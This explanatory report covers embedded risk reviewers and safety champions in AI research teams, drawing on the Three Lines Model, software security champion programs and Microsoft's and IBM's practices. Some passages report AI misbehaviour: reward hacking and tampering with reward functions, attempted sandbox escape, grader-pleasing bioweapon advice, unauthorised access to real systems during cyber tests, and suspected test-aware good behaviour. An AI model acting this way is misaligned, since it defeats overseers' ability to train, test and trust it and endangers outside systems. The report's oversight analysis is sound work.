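# Embedded risk reviewers and safety champions inside AI research teams

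## What are embedded risk reviewers and safety champions?

Embedded risk reviewers and safety champions check the risks of research from inside the team doing it. An embedded reviewer is a risk specialist who works day to day in a research team but belongs to the company's separate risk function. A champion is a researcher or engineer on the team who is trained to raise safety, security or privacy matters alongside their normal job. The champion's role comes from software security and privacy. Both roles differ from gate review, in which work stops at a fixed point until someone outside the team approves it.

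### One change to a training run

A hypothetical but ordinary case shows the difference. An AI company is two weeks into training a model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks by trial and error and a program scores each attempt. A task together with its automatic scoring is called an RL environment. The model's progress on coding has stalled, so a researcher wants to add forty new coding environments. The researcher hasn't noticed that a line in their configuration file passes the scoring program everything the model wrote, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. If the change goes in, training will favour reasoning that scores well, which will make the reasoning less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing.

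Suppose first that the company has a gate for changes to a run. The researcher fills in a form ("forty coding environments, same format as before"), and a risk specialist who has never looked at this run reads it on Thursday. The form is accurate as far as the researcher knows, so the specialist approves it. The team has lost two days and the faulty line is still there. A more suspicious specialist would ask for samples and might well find it, but that would take a few more days. If the company's only gate is before release, the team adds the environments to the run on Tuesday afternoon, and the reviewer first sees the finished model weeks later.

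A champion is the researcher's teammate and is reading the code change anyway. Her training covered this mistake, so at best she opens a few of the scorer's inputs, sees the reasoning there and asks for a fix that takes an hour. At worst, she has her own deadline on Wednesday, the research lead who decides her bonus wants better coding scores by Friday, and she skims the code without opening the inputs. If the researcher disagrees with her, she can argue or escalate, which means taking the concern to someone with more authority, outside the team if necessary, but she cannot forbid the change.

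An embedded reviewer heard about the stalled scores at Monday's meeting, so he expects something like this. Checking it is his job, and he has time to draw a proper sample. If the research lead wants to go ahead anyway, the reviewer takes the matter to the head of risk, who also sets his pay. If the company has given him stop authority, the power to halt an experiment or training run until someone resolves the concern, he can halt the run himself. His job gets harder later, once he has suggested half the checks the team uses and become friends with its members.

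The faulty line is based on a real case. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exposed the chain of thought to the scoring process in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same technical error had already affected two earlier models. Redwood, an AI safety research group, speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping this mistake out of all of them. It thinks inspecting 100 random scorer inputs would probably have caught the error. If 8% of inputs show the fault and the draws are independent, the chance that none of the 100 shows it is $0.92^{100}$, or about one in 4,000. A separate, earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would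 catch it at most about one time in a hundred. Redwood adds that the person looking has to know that exposed reasoning counts as a fault. A champion's training or a specialist's background is supposed to provide that knowledge.

### The Three Lines Model

The champion and the embedded reviewer may sit side by side and ask the same questions, but they hold different places in the organisation. The usual terms for those places come from a scheme that spread through banking after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for companies' in-house auditors, published a version in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense" and rewrote it in 2020 as the Three Lines Model. A further revision replaced the 2020 text on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*.

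The first line is the people who do the work and own its risks. The second line is specialists who help them manage those risks, and who also monitor and challenge how they do it. The third line, internal audit, gives the board an independent judgement on whether the other two are doing their jobs, and takes no management decisions. In the 2020 text, managing risk remains part of the first line's role however many specialists advise on it.

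*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI developers. At a medium-sized laboratory, the first line runs from the research leads in charge of individual projects up to the executive responsible for research or product development. The second line is mainly the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, with a chief risk officer solely accountable for the risk process. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board. Schuett found no public sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted the model, and noted that the laboratories usually had no dedicated risk team or internal audit team.

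Schuett notes that his case for the model is theoretical. In a 2015 survey, three quarters of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisations followed it, but Schuett could find no high-quality study, in any industry, of whether it reduces risk. The model is useful here mostly for asking who is accountable to whom.

The Three Lines Model doesn't include a champion role, so placing one takes some inference. A champion's main job is research. The research lead assigns her tasks, judges her work and answers for the project's risks. Taking a course on reward hacking (a model earning a high score without doing the intended task) doesn't change this, so she stays in the first line. The embedded reviewer sits with the research team, but his reporting line hasn't changed, so he stays in the second. The IIA's 2020 text supports this reading because it distinguishes the lines by role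 and leaves the organisation chart to each company.

That looseness also makes champions hard to classify. The IIA allows one person to hold both first-line and second-line responsibilities, and a champion is doing second-line work whenever she challenges colleagues' designs. The 2026 revision blurs the boundary further. Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that its second line, defined by expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, could include information security, the finance department and even production supervisors. Reporting lines and ownership of the risk make a better test than activity alone, which would put every good champion in the second line and make the term of little use to a company. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, gives some support for this. In his summary, second-line functions keep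 enough organisational separation to spot patterns and emerging risks, and a champion has no such separation from her own team.

The authority to stop work fits awkwardly into this scheme. Schuett puts a legal team in the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance, and in the second if it only supports others and has no decision-making power. Read strictly, this would exclude a reviewer who can halt a training run from the second line. The more sensible reading is probably that a veto does not make the reviewer the owner of the experiment, because the research lead still chooses what to train and answers for the result. But a reviewer who approves every small day-to-day decision comes close to running the project.

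### Four roles that look alike

Two more roles are easy to confuse with these. The first is a full-time risk specialist whom the research team hires itself. This specialist may know as much as anyone in the risk function but is still in the first line, because the research lead hires and appraises them. The second is the embedded outside evaluator, who is employed by another organisation but works inside an AI company to assess its risks. In the IIA's terms, this role is closest to an external assurance provider, which is outside all three lines.

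Outside evaluators of this kind are very new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe a model during training and talk directly to staff, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators permanently stationing inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. In November, OpenAI signed up four assessors on narrower terms, with access that depends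 on what each evaluation needs, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Reviewers at the same company can be funded differently. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, while METR was to fund its own and says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

The first three rows of the table follow from the definitions, though a real company may well blur these distinctions. The last row is based on the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

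| Role | Employer | Who sets pay and appraisal | Share of time on risk | Access | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion (first line) | The AI company, in the research team | Research manager | A small part, beside the normal job | Everything a team member sees | None of her own; can object and escalate |
| Full-time risk specialist in the research team (first line) | The AI company, in the research team | Research manager | All | Everything a team member sees | Whatever the research lead delegates, and can take back |
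| Embedded reviewer (second line) | The AI company, in the risk function | Head of the risk function | All or most | Close to a team member's, plus the risk function's own records | Escalation outside the team; stop authority if the company grants it |
| Embedded outside evaluator (outside the three lines) | Another organisation | That organisation, though the AI company may fund the work | All, for a set assignment or a longer posting | From employee-like, with exclusions such as customer data and model architecture (METR at Anthropic), to what each evaluation needs (OpenAI) | The reported terms concern what evaluators may publish, not halting work |

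The second and third rows matter most in practice. To researchers, the two specialists seem nearly the same until one of them wants to say no to the research lead.

### Why research is hard to gate

A gate works best when the team carries out the plan that the reviewer approved, and training a large model doesn't fit that description well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the company was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to rule on each flag, and faults accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and it let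 each one back only after fixing and recertifying it.

The freeze was a gate and uncovered many problems, but it also halted changes for a month, which a company cannot do every time a researcher has an idea. Even under the rebuilt process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms and left flawed environments in training. Someone who knew those environments well might have recognised the flags as genuine, or might have grown fond of the environments and dismissed the flags even faster. Anthropic's account concerns automated monitors, human adjudicators and the environments' owners, so it gives no direct evidence on how champions or embedded reviewers would have done.

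The risky choice can also be very small. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. A researcher would be unlikely to list that as a risk on an approval form, but someone who reads the model's outputs every day has a fair chance of finding the notes odd.

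Small choices of this kind can add up to serious problems. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real RL environments, all of which had either let a model cheat in an earlier run or been found on inspection to allow cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox (the sealed computing environment meant to contain it), attacked simulated outside systems, tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic ran the experiment itself and used a higher concentration of flawed environments than a normal run would contain, so the results don't establish how often such environments cause this behavior in practice.

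A late gate also cannot prevent harm that occurs before release. METR made this point in January 2025, arguing that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions during cybersecurity evaluations, after a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment left the internet open to them. The models were being tested with their cyber safeguards deliberately off, so a review of the product customers would eventually receive, with safeguards on, would have come too late and examined a different configuration.

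Companies do not rely on release gates alone. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI runs a suite of evaluations on models before deployment and does not deploy one whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough safeguards. The framework also allows for risk assessment during development and covers some risks from internal use. Companies can also use gates much earlier than release. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and a gate is well suited to such a simple check. The argument for putting a person inside the team is strongest for decisions that nobody could have specified in advance.

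### Context against independence

The same closeness that lets a reviewer notice an odd code comment exposes that reviewer to two dangers.

Capture occurs when a reviewer comes to serve the interests, or share the assumptions, of the people they review. It does not require bad faith, since a reviewer who hears every day that a shortcut is harmless may stop asking about it.

Self-review means judging work that one helped design or advised on. For example, an embedded reviewer who proposes a new scoring rule and later approves the run that uses it is partly reviewing their own work.

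The standard criticisms of the second line that Schuett collects include that risk specialists who sit too close to the people chasing profit can take on their appetite for risk, and that specialists may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Moving the reviewer into the team considerably reduces the second problem but worsens the first, though by how much is an empirical question. Moving the reviewer back out to a gate has the reverse effect.

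No reporting line removes the tension completely. The IIA's 2020 text describes the second line as "never fully independent from management", so even a well-protected embedded reviewer is independent of the research team but not of the company. The IIA has a stricter rule for internal auditors, who must decline to give assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for. A company could extend that rule to its embedded reviewers, but the reviewer who designed Tuesday's new check would then have to leave Friday's approval to a colleague from the risk function who did not help design the check and knows much less about the run.

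## What do security and privacy champion programs achieve?

Software companies began appointing champions because they had too few security specialists. The 130 firms in Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) employed 3,572 software security specialists and 267,731 developers, or one specialist for every 75 developers. BSIMM, the Building Security In Maturity Model, is a survey in which assessors interview firms and record which security activities they carry out. The first nine firms to take part, in 2008, already had 710 champions, and the 130 firms of 2023 had 7,427.

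Asthana, Ifland and colleagues, writing in 2019 for the software industry group SAFECode, describe a development team that has to release its product tomorrow but hasn't finished its risk assessment. The team asks the head of product security for an exception, and the head, who gets such requests all the time, grants it. So the requirement to finish the assessment doesn't delay a release when a customer is impatient enough. The developers see the security staff as "bad cops" and would rather not invite them to planning meetings. Universities seldom teach software security, and employers seldom ask about it when they hire developers. Each team also works in its own way, so someone who knows the team has to translate the company's rules.

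Companies first tried cheaper, ad hoc remedies. They ran hacking exercises and hoped developers would apply the lessons, or told a senior developer to deal with a worrying scanner report. Asthana and colleagues say these efforts usually struggled or failed because they lacked management backing and a program to connect them. They draw on experience at companies such as Siemens, Boeing and Dell, but give no figures.

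### How a program runs

The security nonprofit OWASP publishes SAMM, a model for assessing how mature a company's software security is. SAMM defines a champion as a developer, tester or product manager who has a set number of hours each week for security, attends regular briefings and receives extra training. Recommendations for the number of hours vary. Cankurt's *Building a Security Champions Program* recommends 10–20% of working time, or four to eight hours a week. The sample charter on the same page allows 5–10%, with a cap of four hours, and advises a company that needs more than that to hire a security engineer. A champion with eight hours a week can read most of her team's risky code changes, but two hours is only enough to attend a meeting and answer a few messages.

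In Cankurt's version of the job, a champion reads only the changes that touch logins, permissions, encryption or personal data. She takes the first look at warnings from automated scanners, throws out the false alarms and either fixes the real flaws or writes them up for a colleague. She answers questions that would otherwise wait for the central security team, such as whether some piece of data is safe to store in a browser. Once or twice a month she meets the other champions and the central team to compare notes.

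In Cankurt's guide, a champion calls the central team when a problem exceeds her knowledge, such as designing a cryptographic protocol or running a penetration test (a simulated attack on the company's own system). Her message should explain what her own team is trying to do, what worries her and which options she has considered. This is sensible advice for a champion who lacks expertise, but it helps less when she knows what is wrong and her manager has overruled her. She then needs someone with authority over the manager and some protection from retaliation. Cankurt comes from security sales and gives no source for several of his numbers, so his guide is better evidence of common practice than of what works.

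Guides also disagree about whether a company should appoint champions or wait for volunteers. The UK Health Security Agency's *Security champions* requires every delivery team to nominate at least one, while Cankurt advises against forcing the role on anyone. Requiring a champion on every team will give the job to some people who don't want it, but relying on volunteers will leave some teams without one, and a team in which nobody is interested in security may well be the one that most needs a champion.

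OWASP's *Security Champions* includes an organiser's account of running a champfions programme for four years at a company with more than 15 development teams. The organiser first asked each team leader to designate a champion, then held a compulsory two-hour meeting every week, with a lecture and homework. The meetings took up more than thirty hours of developers' time a week, not counting homework. Within a few weeks many champions had stopped attending, and they said the amount of material was overwhelming. The meetings began with time for the champions' own security problems, but they brought hardly any because they didn't yet know enough to notice them.

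The organiser then limited the group to volunteers, replaced the lectures with workshops and met every two weeks. About half of the original champions came back. They were more engaged and spotted more problems, but several teams now had no champion.

Projects at this company needed formal acceptance from the central security team, which sometimes delayed them. The organiser delegated part of the acceptance work to the champions, so teams with their own champion no longer risked the delay. This led most teams to want one. Later the organiser asked each champion to teach short sessions on particular vulnerabilities, and noticed that the champions took much more responsibility for security afterwards. Some repeated the sessions for their own teams. By the end, the program had more members than the company had teams.

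The organiser is judging their own program and reports no counts of flaws or days saved. Still, the account is unusually frank about what went wrong. Its most useful detail is the delegated acceptance, which is a plausible way for champions to make review faster. The company still requires approval, but a developer now approves her teammates' work, and sometimes her own, on behalf of a team that wanted a champion partly to avoid a delay.

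Most of the remaining advice concerns keeping volunteers. Cankurt wants managers to count security work in performance reviews and promotions, and considers pizza and stickers an insulting reward for a job that takes up to eight hours a week. To prevent burnout, he suggests a written limit on the role and a 12-month term, so that a tired champion can step down without seeming to fail. He also warns companies not to blame champions for flaws that their teams release. There is little evidence on burnout, and the best is probably those early OWASP meetings that people stopped attending.

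### What champions say about the job

*Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023) is the largest survey of champions here, with 73 respondents and 11 interviews at Visma, a large Norwegian software company. Volunteers and assigned champions differed in their motives and in how they described their tasks, so champions at the same company could be doing noticeably different jobs. The researchers also found problems with how Visma introduced champions to the role, trained them and communicated with them. These findings are useful to someone who runs a program, but they come from one company and rely on what champions said about themselves, and such a survey tends to miss people who have already given up. The findings also cannot show whether Visma's software became safer.

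Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, came closer to testing the effect on practice. They followed the appointment of champions in five development teams at a large e-commerce company, used SAMM to measure how far each team adopted secure practices, and held 15 interviews with the champions and developers. Adoption varied widely between the teams, and the champions varied in their security knowledge and commitment to the role. The champions agreed, however, that neither the company's security experts nor its management supported them enough.

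Since all five teams had champions, having one cannot explain why some adopted more secure practices than others. The difference might come from the champions' knowledge and commitment, the teams' workload, or the state of their code before the champions were appointed. Five teams are too few to separate these explanations. Sasse and colleagues conclude that appointing individuals isn't enough without resources and a commitment from the whole organisation, which fits what the champions told them. The study didn't compare these teams with teams that had well-supported champions, so it doesn't show how much better those would have done.

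Privacy champions face a similar problem with less formal backing. *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* (Tahaei, Vaniea and Rashid, 2022) draws on interviews with 12 of them, published in Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021). The champions cared strongly about promoting privacy, and many felt empathy for users. They worked largely through conversation, raising privacy at the water cooler or in a company chat channel and getting teams with different priorities to talk to each other. Where nobody had dedicated time for privacy, it became a low priority or something to consider after the design was finished. Some champions were prepared to leave a company that treated privacy badly, and their team would then lose its best critic.

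The researchers recommend that managers reward champions with money, public credit or even a T-shirt, and that companies write standard privacy procedures so that champions can cite more than their own opinion. The interviews are good evidence of how committed people work, but poor evidence of what happens when a manager picks the least busy developer and sends her for training.

In *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law*, Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed 12 user interface designers who argue for privacy in their work out of conviction. They found five of them through articles the designers had written on the subject. Most of the designers' difficulties came from other people's power over the product. At one designer's company, a debate over a cookie consent banner reached management, which told the team to do only the minimum necessary. Another designer expected privacy to be the first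 thing dropped when a project ran short of time, and a third put the chance of changing anything at a big company at "like zero".

Even designers with some influence didn't always know what to ask for. The European Union's data protection law sets broad principles, but one designer had never come across good examples of how to apply them when designing a screen. They found web accessibility much easier, because good and bad examples of it are plentiful. Without such guidance, some participants relied on their own knowledge or gut feeling. One team also had more success persuading stakeholders when it could show them a published collection of good and bad designs that explained what was wrong with the bad ones.

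Managers also came up when Iwaya, Babar and Rashid (2022) interviewed 30 software practitioners from 29 companies for *Privacy Engineering in the Wild*. Privacy suffered where managers knew little about it, gave it low priority or offered no incentive to train. Since these studies agree, it is fairly likely that a champion's effect depends on her manager. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, though, because interviewees seldom say that their own work gets too much support.

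Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017), in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture*, raise a more basic objection to how companies use champions. Security managers usually base policies on the official description of how people work, which causes friction where the real work is different. Parkin, who presented the analysis on the research blog Bentham's Gaze, thought employees' survey responses showed an opportunity for staff to shape policy from the ground up. But champions tended to act as local representatives of a policy that someone else had already settled. A champion who only passes rules on to her team has no good way to tell the security department when nobody can follow them.

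### The 25% figure

In the 2023 BSIMM report, the 80 firms with champions scored on average 25% higher than the 50 firms without them, a figure that advocates of champion programs often repeat. A firm's score is the number of security activities, out of a possible 126, that assessors find it carrying out. Black Duck also gives the difference as 13 activities.

The two figures for the difference, 13 activities and 25%, are inconsistent. Thirteen more activities is a 25% increase only if the firms without champions averaged 52, which would put the average for all 130 firms at 60. That looks much too high, because the scorecard for the following edition of Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* gives an average of about 47 activities per firm. Perhaps someone divided the 13 by the higher average instead of the lower one. In that case, the firms with champions did about a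 third more activities, and the 25% that advocates cite understates the difference.

Whatever its exact size, the gap in scores doesn't show that champions caused it. In *BSIMM14*, a post for the report's publisher, Freeman (2023) writes that the decision to run a champion program "has a measurable impact" on scores, and the report's executive summary uses the same words. The appendix on champions adds a caveat that is repeated less often than the number. Having a program and scoring well appear to go together, but "we don't have enough data to say which is the cause".

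Part of the gap comes from BSIMM's scoring, which counts creating a group of champions, training it and identifying new members as three of its 126 activities. A firm that does all three gets three points for having a champion program, even if the champions have no effect on anything else.

A bigger difficulty is that older security programs score higher and are also more likely to have champions. Of the 49 firms with more than one BSIMM assessment, 78% had champions, compared with 52% of firms with only one. A firm that has worked on security for ten years has had time to write standards, buy scanners and train its staff, as well as appoint champions.

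A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose champions have no effect. Sixty-five firms have old security programs and do 55 activities each, while another 65 have new programs and do 35 each. If 80% of the old programs and 40% of the new ones have champions, firms with champions average about 48 activities and firms without them average 40. That is a 21% difference, even though the champions had no effect.

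In BSIMM11, 13 of the 15 highest-scoring firms had champions, according to Black Duck. In BSIMM15, 92% of the top-scoring firms had them, compared with fewer than 35% of the lowest-scoring, as Information Security Buzz reported in 2025. The association is consistent, but a large security budget or an interested chief executive could produce it, since either would tend to bring both champions and the other activities that BSIMM counts. Repeating the comparison in more editions does little to rule out these explanations. A better test would record what firms were doing before they appointed champions, then compare them over several years with similar firms that appointed none.

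Firms also choose to take part in BSIMM, and its publisher sells the assessments, so the participants are probably more interested in security than most firms. Black Duck describes the sixteenth edition, released in February 2026, as observational, which is a fair description of the whole series. BSIMM is a useful record of what firms do, but a firm can carry out many security activities and still release a serious flaw.

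### Counting flaws that didn't happen

Most of what researchers know about champions therefore concerns activity, attitudes and maturity scores. BSIMM14 firms with champions were about 40% more likely to run security awareness training and 33% more likely to cover security when new staff joined. Both practices could plausibly make software safer, but these figures don't measure whether they did.

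Maturity scores are more informative because an assessor has to judge how thoroughly a team follows a practice, but there is little data to compare them with. OWASP SAMM based its first benchmark report on only 30 assessments, mostly of multinational companies. The average score was 1.44 out of 3, and OWASP SAMM warns that smaller firms would probably score lower.

A company wants to know how many serious flaws its champions prevented. It can't learn this by counting the flaws they find, because a team that reports five flaws one year and twenty the next may have a better champion or worse code. Cankurt suggests comparing how many flaws reach customers from teams with and without champions. That is closer to the right measure, but teams with a keen volunteer were probably more careful to begin with.

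Serious flaws are also rare, which makes a fair comparison slow. Suppose a team releases one serious flaw a year on average, and a champion halves that. If flaws arrive independently, a company would need about 47 team-years of data on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With sixteen teams, half of them assigned champions at random, that takes about six years. If serious flaws were ten times rarer, it would take about sixty years. This is probably part of why companies count workshop attendance instead.

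Some changes to how developers work are much easier to test than champion programs. In an experiment by Tahaei and colleagues, 400 people with experience developing mobile apps chose between personalised and non-personalised advertising for an app. The researchers varied how the options described the consequences for users' privacy. Participants who saw those consequences spelled out were significantly more likely to choose the option that collects less data. The choice was hypothetical, so the experiment didn't measure what anyone later built, but it shows cause and effect, which none of the champion studies can. It also suggests that a company should sometimes fix the form or the tool before asking a volunteer to remind everyone about privacy.

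### From software flaws to AI research

Some AI companies, including Microsoft, have already adopted the champion role. The practical arrangements should transfer without much trouble. An AI researcher with a deadline will neglect an unpaid extra duty for the same reasons a web developer would, so she needs protected hours and a manager who gives her credit for the work. She also needs regular contact with champions on other teams, because a mistake like Anthropic's exposed reasoning can recur wherever groups build training environments separately. A champion who had seen the mistake once could have warned the others at their next meeting.

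AI companies can also borrow training methods from security. One activity BSIMM counts is teaching with material from the company's own history, and AI companies now have plenty of it. The exposed reasoning is now, in effect, a known class of flaw, and it makes a good lesson because the fault, the check for it and the fix are all clear.

Security champions work mostly with flaws of that kind. The standard example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a box meant for something like a name, and the program runs them. Developers have understood this flaw for decades. Scanners check for it, and a well-tested coding method makes the database treat whatever the user types as plain text. A champion with modest training can recognise the problem and quickly tell a colleague how to fix it.

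For many AI risks, champions have no scanner to settle whether a problem exists and no standard repair to ask for. Suppose a champion's daily reading of a model's outputs leads her to suspect that it behaves well in tests because it can tell that they are tests. She may be right, but if her evidence is two odd transcripts, the research lead can fairly reply that they prove very little. Similarly, the designers whom Yao and colleagues interviewed had a broad principle to defend and few examples of what following it looks like.

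AI champions could end up focusing on problems that already have a checklist. Iwaya and colleagues found that the practitioners they studied widely used encryption but used other privacy protections less often. Encryption is valuable, but it doesn't stop a company from collecting data it shouldn't have. Similarly, an AI champion might carefully check every week that the sandbox is sealed but never ask whether the experiment inside it is a good idea.

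The complaint by Becker and colleagues is more pressing in AI safety because the field is still unsettled. If the central risk function doesn't yet know which warning signs matter, a champion who only passes its rules down to her team wastes what she sees every day. She should also report oddities to the risk function, including ones that no rule covers. The risk function then needs people with time to read the reports, and it is easy to leave that cost out of the budget.

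Delegated approval, which made teams want champions in OWASP's example, is the feature that transfers worst to AI research. It can work for simple checks with a clear answer. But when approving a new training method requires judgement, the champion is reviewing her manager's project without an agreed standard. She could refer the decision to the central team, as a security champion would. A security specialist has probably seen the flaw before, but in AI research there may be nobody in the company who has.

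## How have AI companies used champions and embedded reviewers?

Microsoft is the best-documented AI company to have tried champions. It opened a central Office of Responsible AI in 2019. In Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), the office's head, Natasha Crampton, writes that no single team or discipline could have done the job. The company therefore put people in each of its main business groups, as it had for privacy, security and accessibility. The champions program followed in 2020, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft itself, so it is more informative about how the process should run than about how often it fails.

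At Microsoft, each business group has a corporate vice president who answers for its compliance and sits on the company's Responsible AI Council. A division lead runs the process day to day with help from champions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) says that senior leaders pick the champions from their own organisations. The champions troubleshoot, train colleagues and advise them on the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for building AI systems. All three roles belong to the business groups, which puts them in the first line of defence. The Office of Responsible AI is the second line because it sets policy and leads reviews of the riskiest uses.

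Microsoft's accounts differ on who the office reports to. Crampton wrote in 2023 that she reported to Brad Smith, the company's president, while a Microsoft article about its IT division describes the office as reporting to the board of directors. Both could be true. Neither account places the office under a product group, which matters most to a champion who needs to escalate a concern past a product manager.

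### A project at Microsoft

Microsoft's IT division uses the company's review tool even for an assistant that tells employees which campus restaurant is serving teriyaki. During design, the team registers the system, describes it and names the champion who should review it. Some answers, such as a plan to publish the system outside the company, trigger extra requirements. Before launch, the team completes a longer release assessment, which covers the data the system will use, the harms it might cause and the team's remedies. Specialists from the central office and from the security and privacy teams review projects that involve generative AI or a sensitive use. The division had more than 80 AI projects under way when Microsoft described these steps.

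In Version 2 of the Standard, released in 2022, Microsoft told teams to complete the underlying impact assessment early, typically while still defining the product, and to get their reviewers' approval before development started. Teams then had to update it at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new release stage. Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, so these details may have changed.

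These are all gates, so a Microsoft champion is partly a gate reviewer who works close to the team. That is a more modest role than checking the work as it happens, but the closeness can still help. A champion in the IT division says the tool brings champions into the design phase, when plans are easy to change. The division also claims that the process saves time by preventing delayed releases and rollbacks, but it gives no figures, and the people making the claim run the process.

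Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* gives the fullest public example of a difficult case. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. Microsoft calls a use "sensitive" if it could deny someone an important service, create a significant risk of harm, or infringe human rights. An employee recognised that these uses might be sensitive and submitted all three through the central tool.

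The local champion worked with the central office, the account team and the customer to assess the risks. A champion can often settle a case by finding an earlier decision on a similar one, but these three cases went to a working group of Aether, a committee of internal experts that advises Microsoft's senior leaders. The working group refused to support the traffic-stop plan because neither the technology nor its safeguards were mature enough to prevent harm when the system made mistakes. It allowed a trial inside the prisons, on condition that people kept control of the system and that the customer trained its staff and consulted Microsoft again before going beyond the trial. The customer dropped the traffic-stop plan.

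The champion in this case had no veto but helped by collecting enough detail for the working group to treat the three uses differently. A reviewer with only a short form might have approved or rejected the whole contract. Microsoft chose the case for a training course and gives no date for it, so it may not be typical.

The case was also easy to notice, because anyone who reads "facial recognition at traffic stops" can see that somebody should review it. A researcher who accidentally passes a model's reasoning to a scoring program can't submit the mistake for review, because they don't know they have made it.

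Microsoft's categories, too, cover only what people might do with a system, so they could miss a bad training method if the finished product had an innocent purpose. The same is true of two more kinds of use that Microsoft's submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists as needing attention. These are "restricted" uses, on which the central office places specific limits, and "unsupported" uses, which the system wasn't designed or evaluated for.

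### Staff and workload

In May 2023, Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later, it reported over 400, more than half of them full time. If the two counts use the same definition, full-time staff account for all of the net growth, rising from 129 to more than 200, while the number who combined the work with another job fell slightly, from about 220 to roughly 200. That number fell even though Microsoft was also adding champions. It had over 140 by then, more than 50 of whom had joined in 2023.

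The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) was critical. It estimated that the 400 people were equivalent to about 300 full-time staff and compared them with an outside count of 7,133 AI employees in March 2023. On those figures, at most about 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce was working on responsibility. The estimate of 300 implies that the part-timers spend about half their time on it. If they spent a fifth, the share would be closer to 3%. Neither percentage measures the quality of the reviews, but a headcount of "people working on responsible AI" can include many people who mostly do other work.

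The main findings in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) are counts of reviews. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, about ten every working day. It also handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases, nearly a quarter of all those submitted since 2019. If there were still about 140 champions and they shared the 2,500 reviews equally, each would have about 18 a year. That seems manageable alongside another job if most of the cases resemble the restaurant assistant.

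Microsoft's structure in 2026 is much the same as before. Vice presidents from every part of the business sit on the council, division leads support them, and champions work inside the product groups. To sort cases, Microsoft now has employees answer a small set of factual questions, and a tool automatically sends them the requirements that fit their answers. This helps people who aren't specialists and should save time, but it makes the result depend on the answers. Microsoft has added quality control to catch mistakes. A champion who knows the project may be better placed to notice a wrong answer, if someone asks her to check.

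Microsoft argues that static assessments work less well for AI agents, whose risks change as they gain memory, tools and permissions, and says its program is moving from checks at fixed points towards continuous governance. The argument for embedding reviewers is similar. But the large numbers Microsoft offers as evidence of progress are mostly counts of reviews before release, and they don't show how often a champion changed a design between checks.

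Some risks are too new to be covered by existing rules, and champions cannot solve that problem alone. In 2025, under one of Microsoft's newer programs, the central office began examining capabilities such as memory and the ability to operate a computer, so that it could guide teams before a formal policy existed. The program also gives champions a plausible place to take anything odd they notice.

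### IBM's focal points

IBM separates two roles that Microsoft tends to combine under the word "champion". An AI ethics focal point officially represents a business unit and is the first person its staff approach with a concern. The advocacy network is a looser group of volunteers who promote IBM's principles among their colleagues. IBM has both because one central board could not oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries, according to Santa Clara University's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible ethical AI*.

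According to IBM (2024), a focal point assessing a proposed use considers the data behind the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later turn it to a harmful purpose. The focal point can deal with an individual project's risks or forward the project to the AI Ethics Board, which IBM has since renamed the Responsible Technology Board. A committee of senior leaders oversees the board, and IBM describes a project office under the chief privacy officer as a liaison between the roles. Forwarded cases therefore go to people with a clear duty to deal with them.

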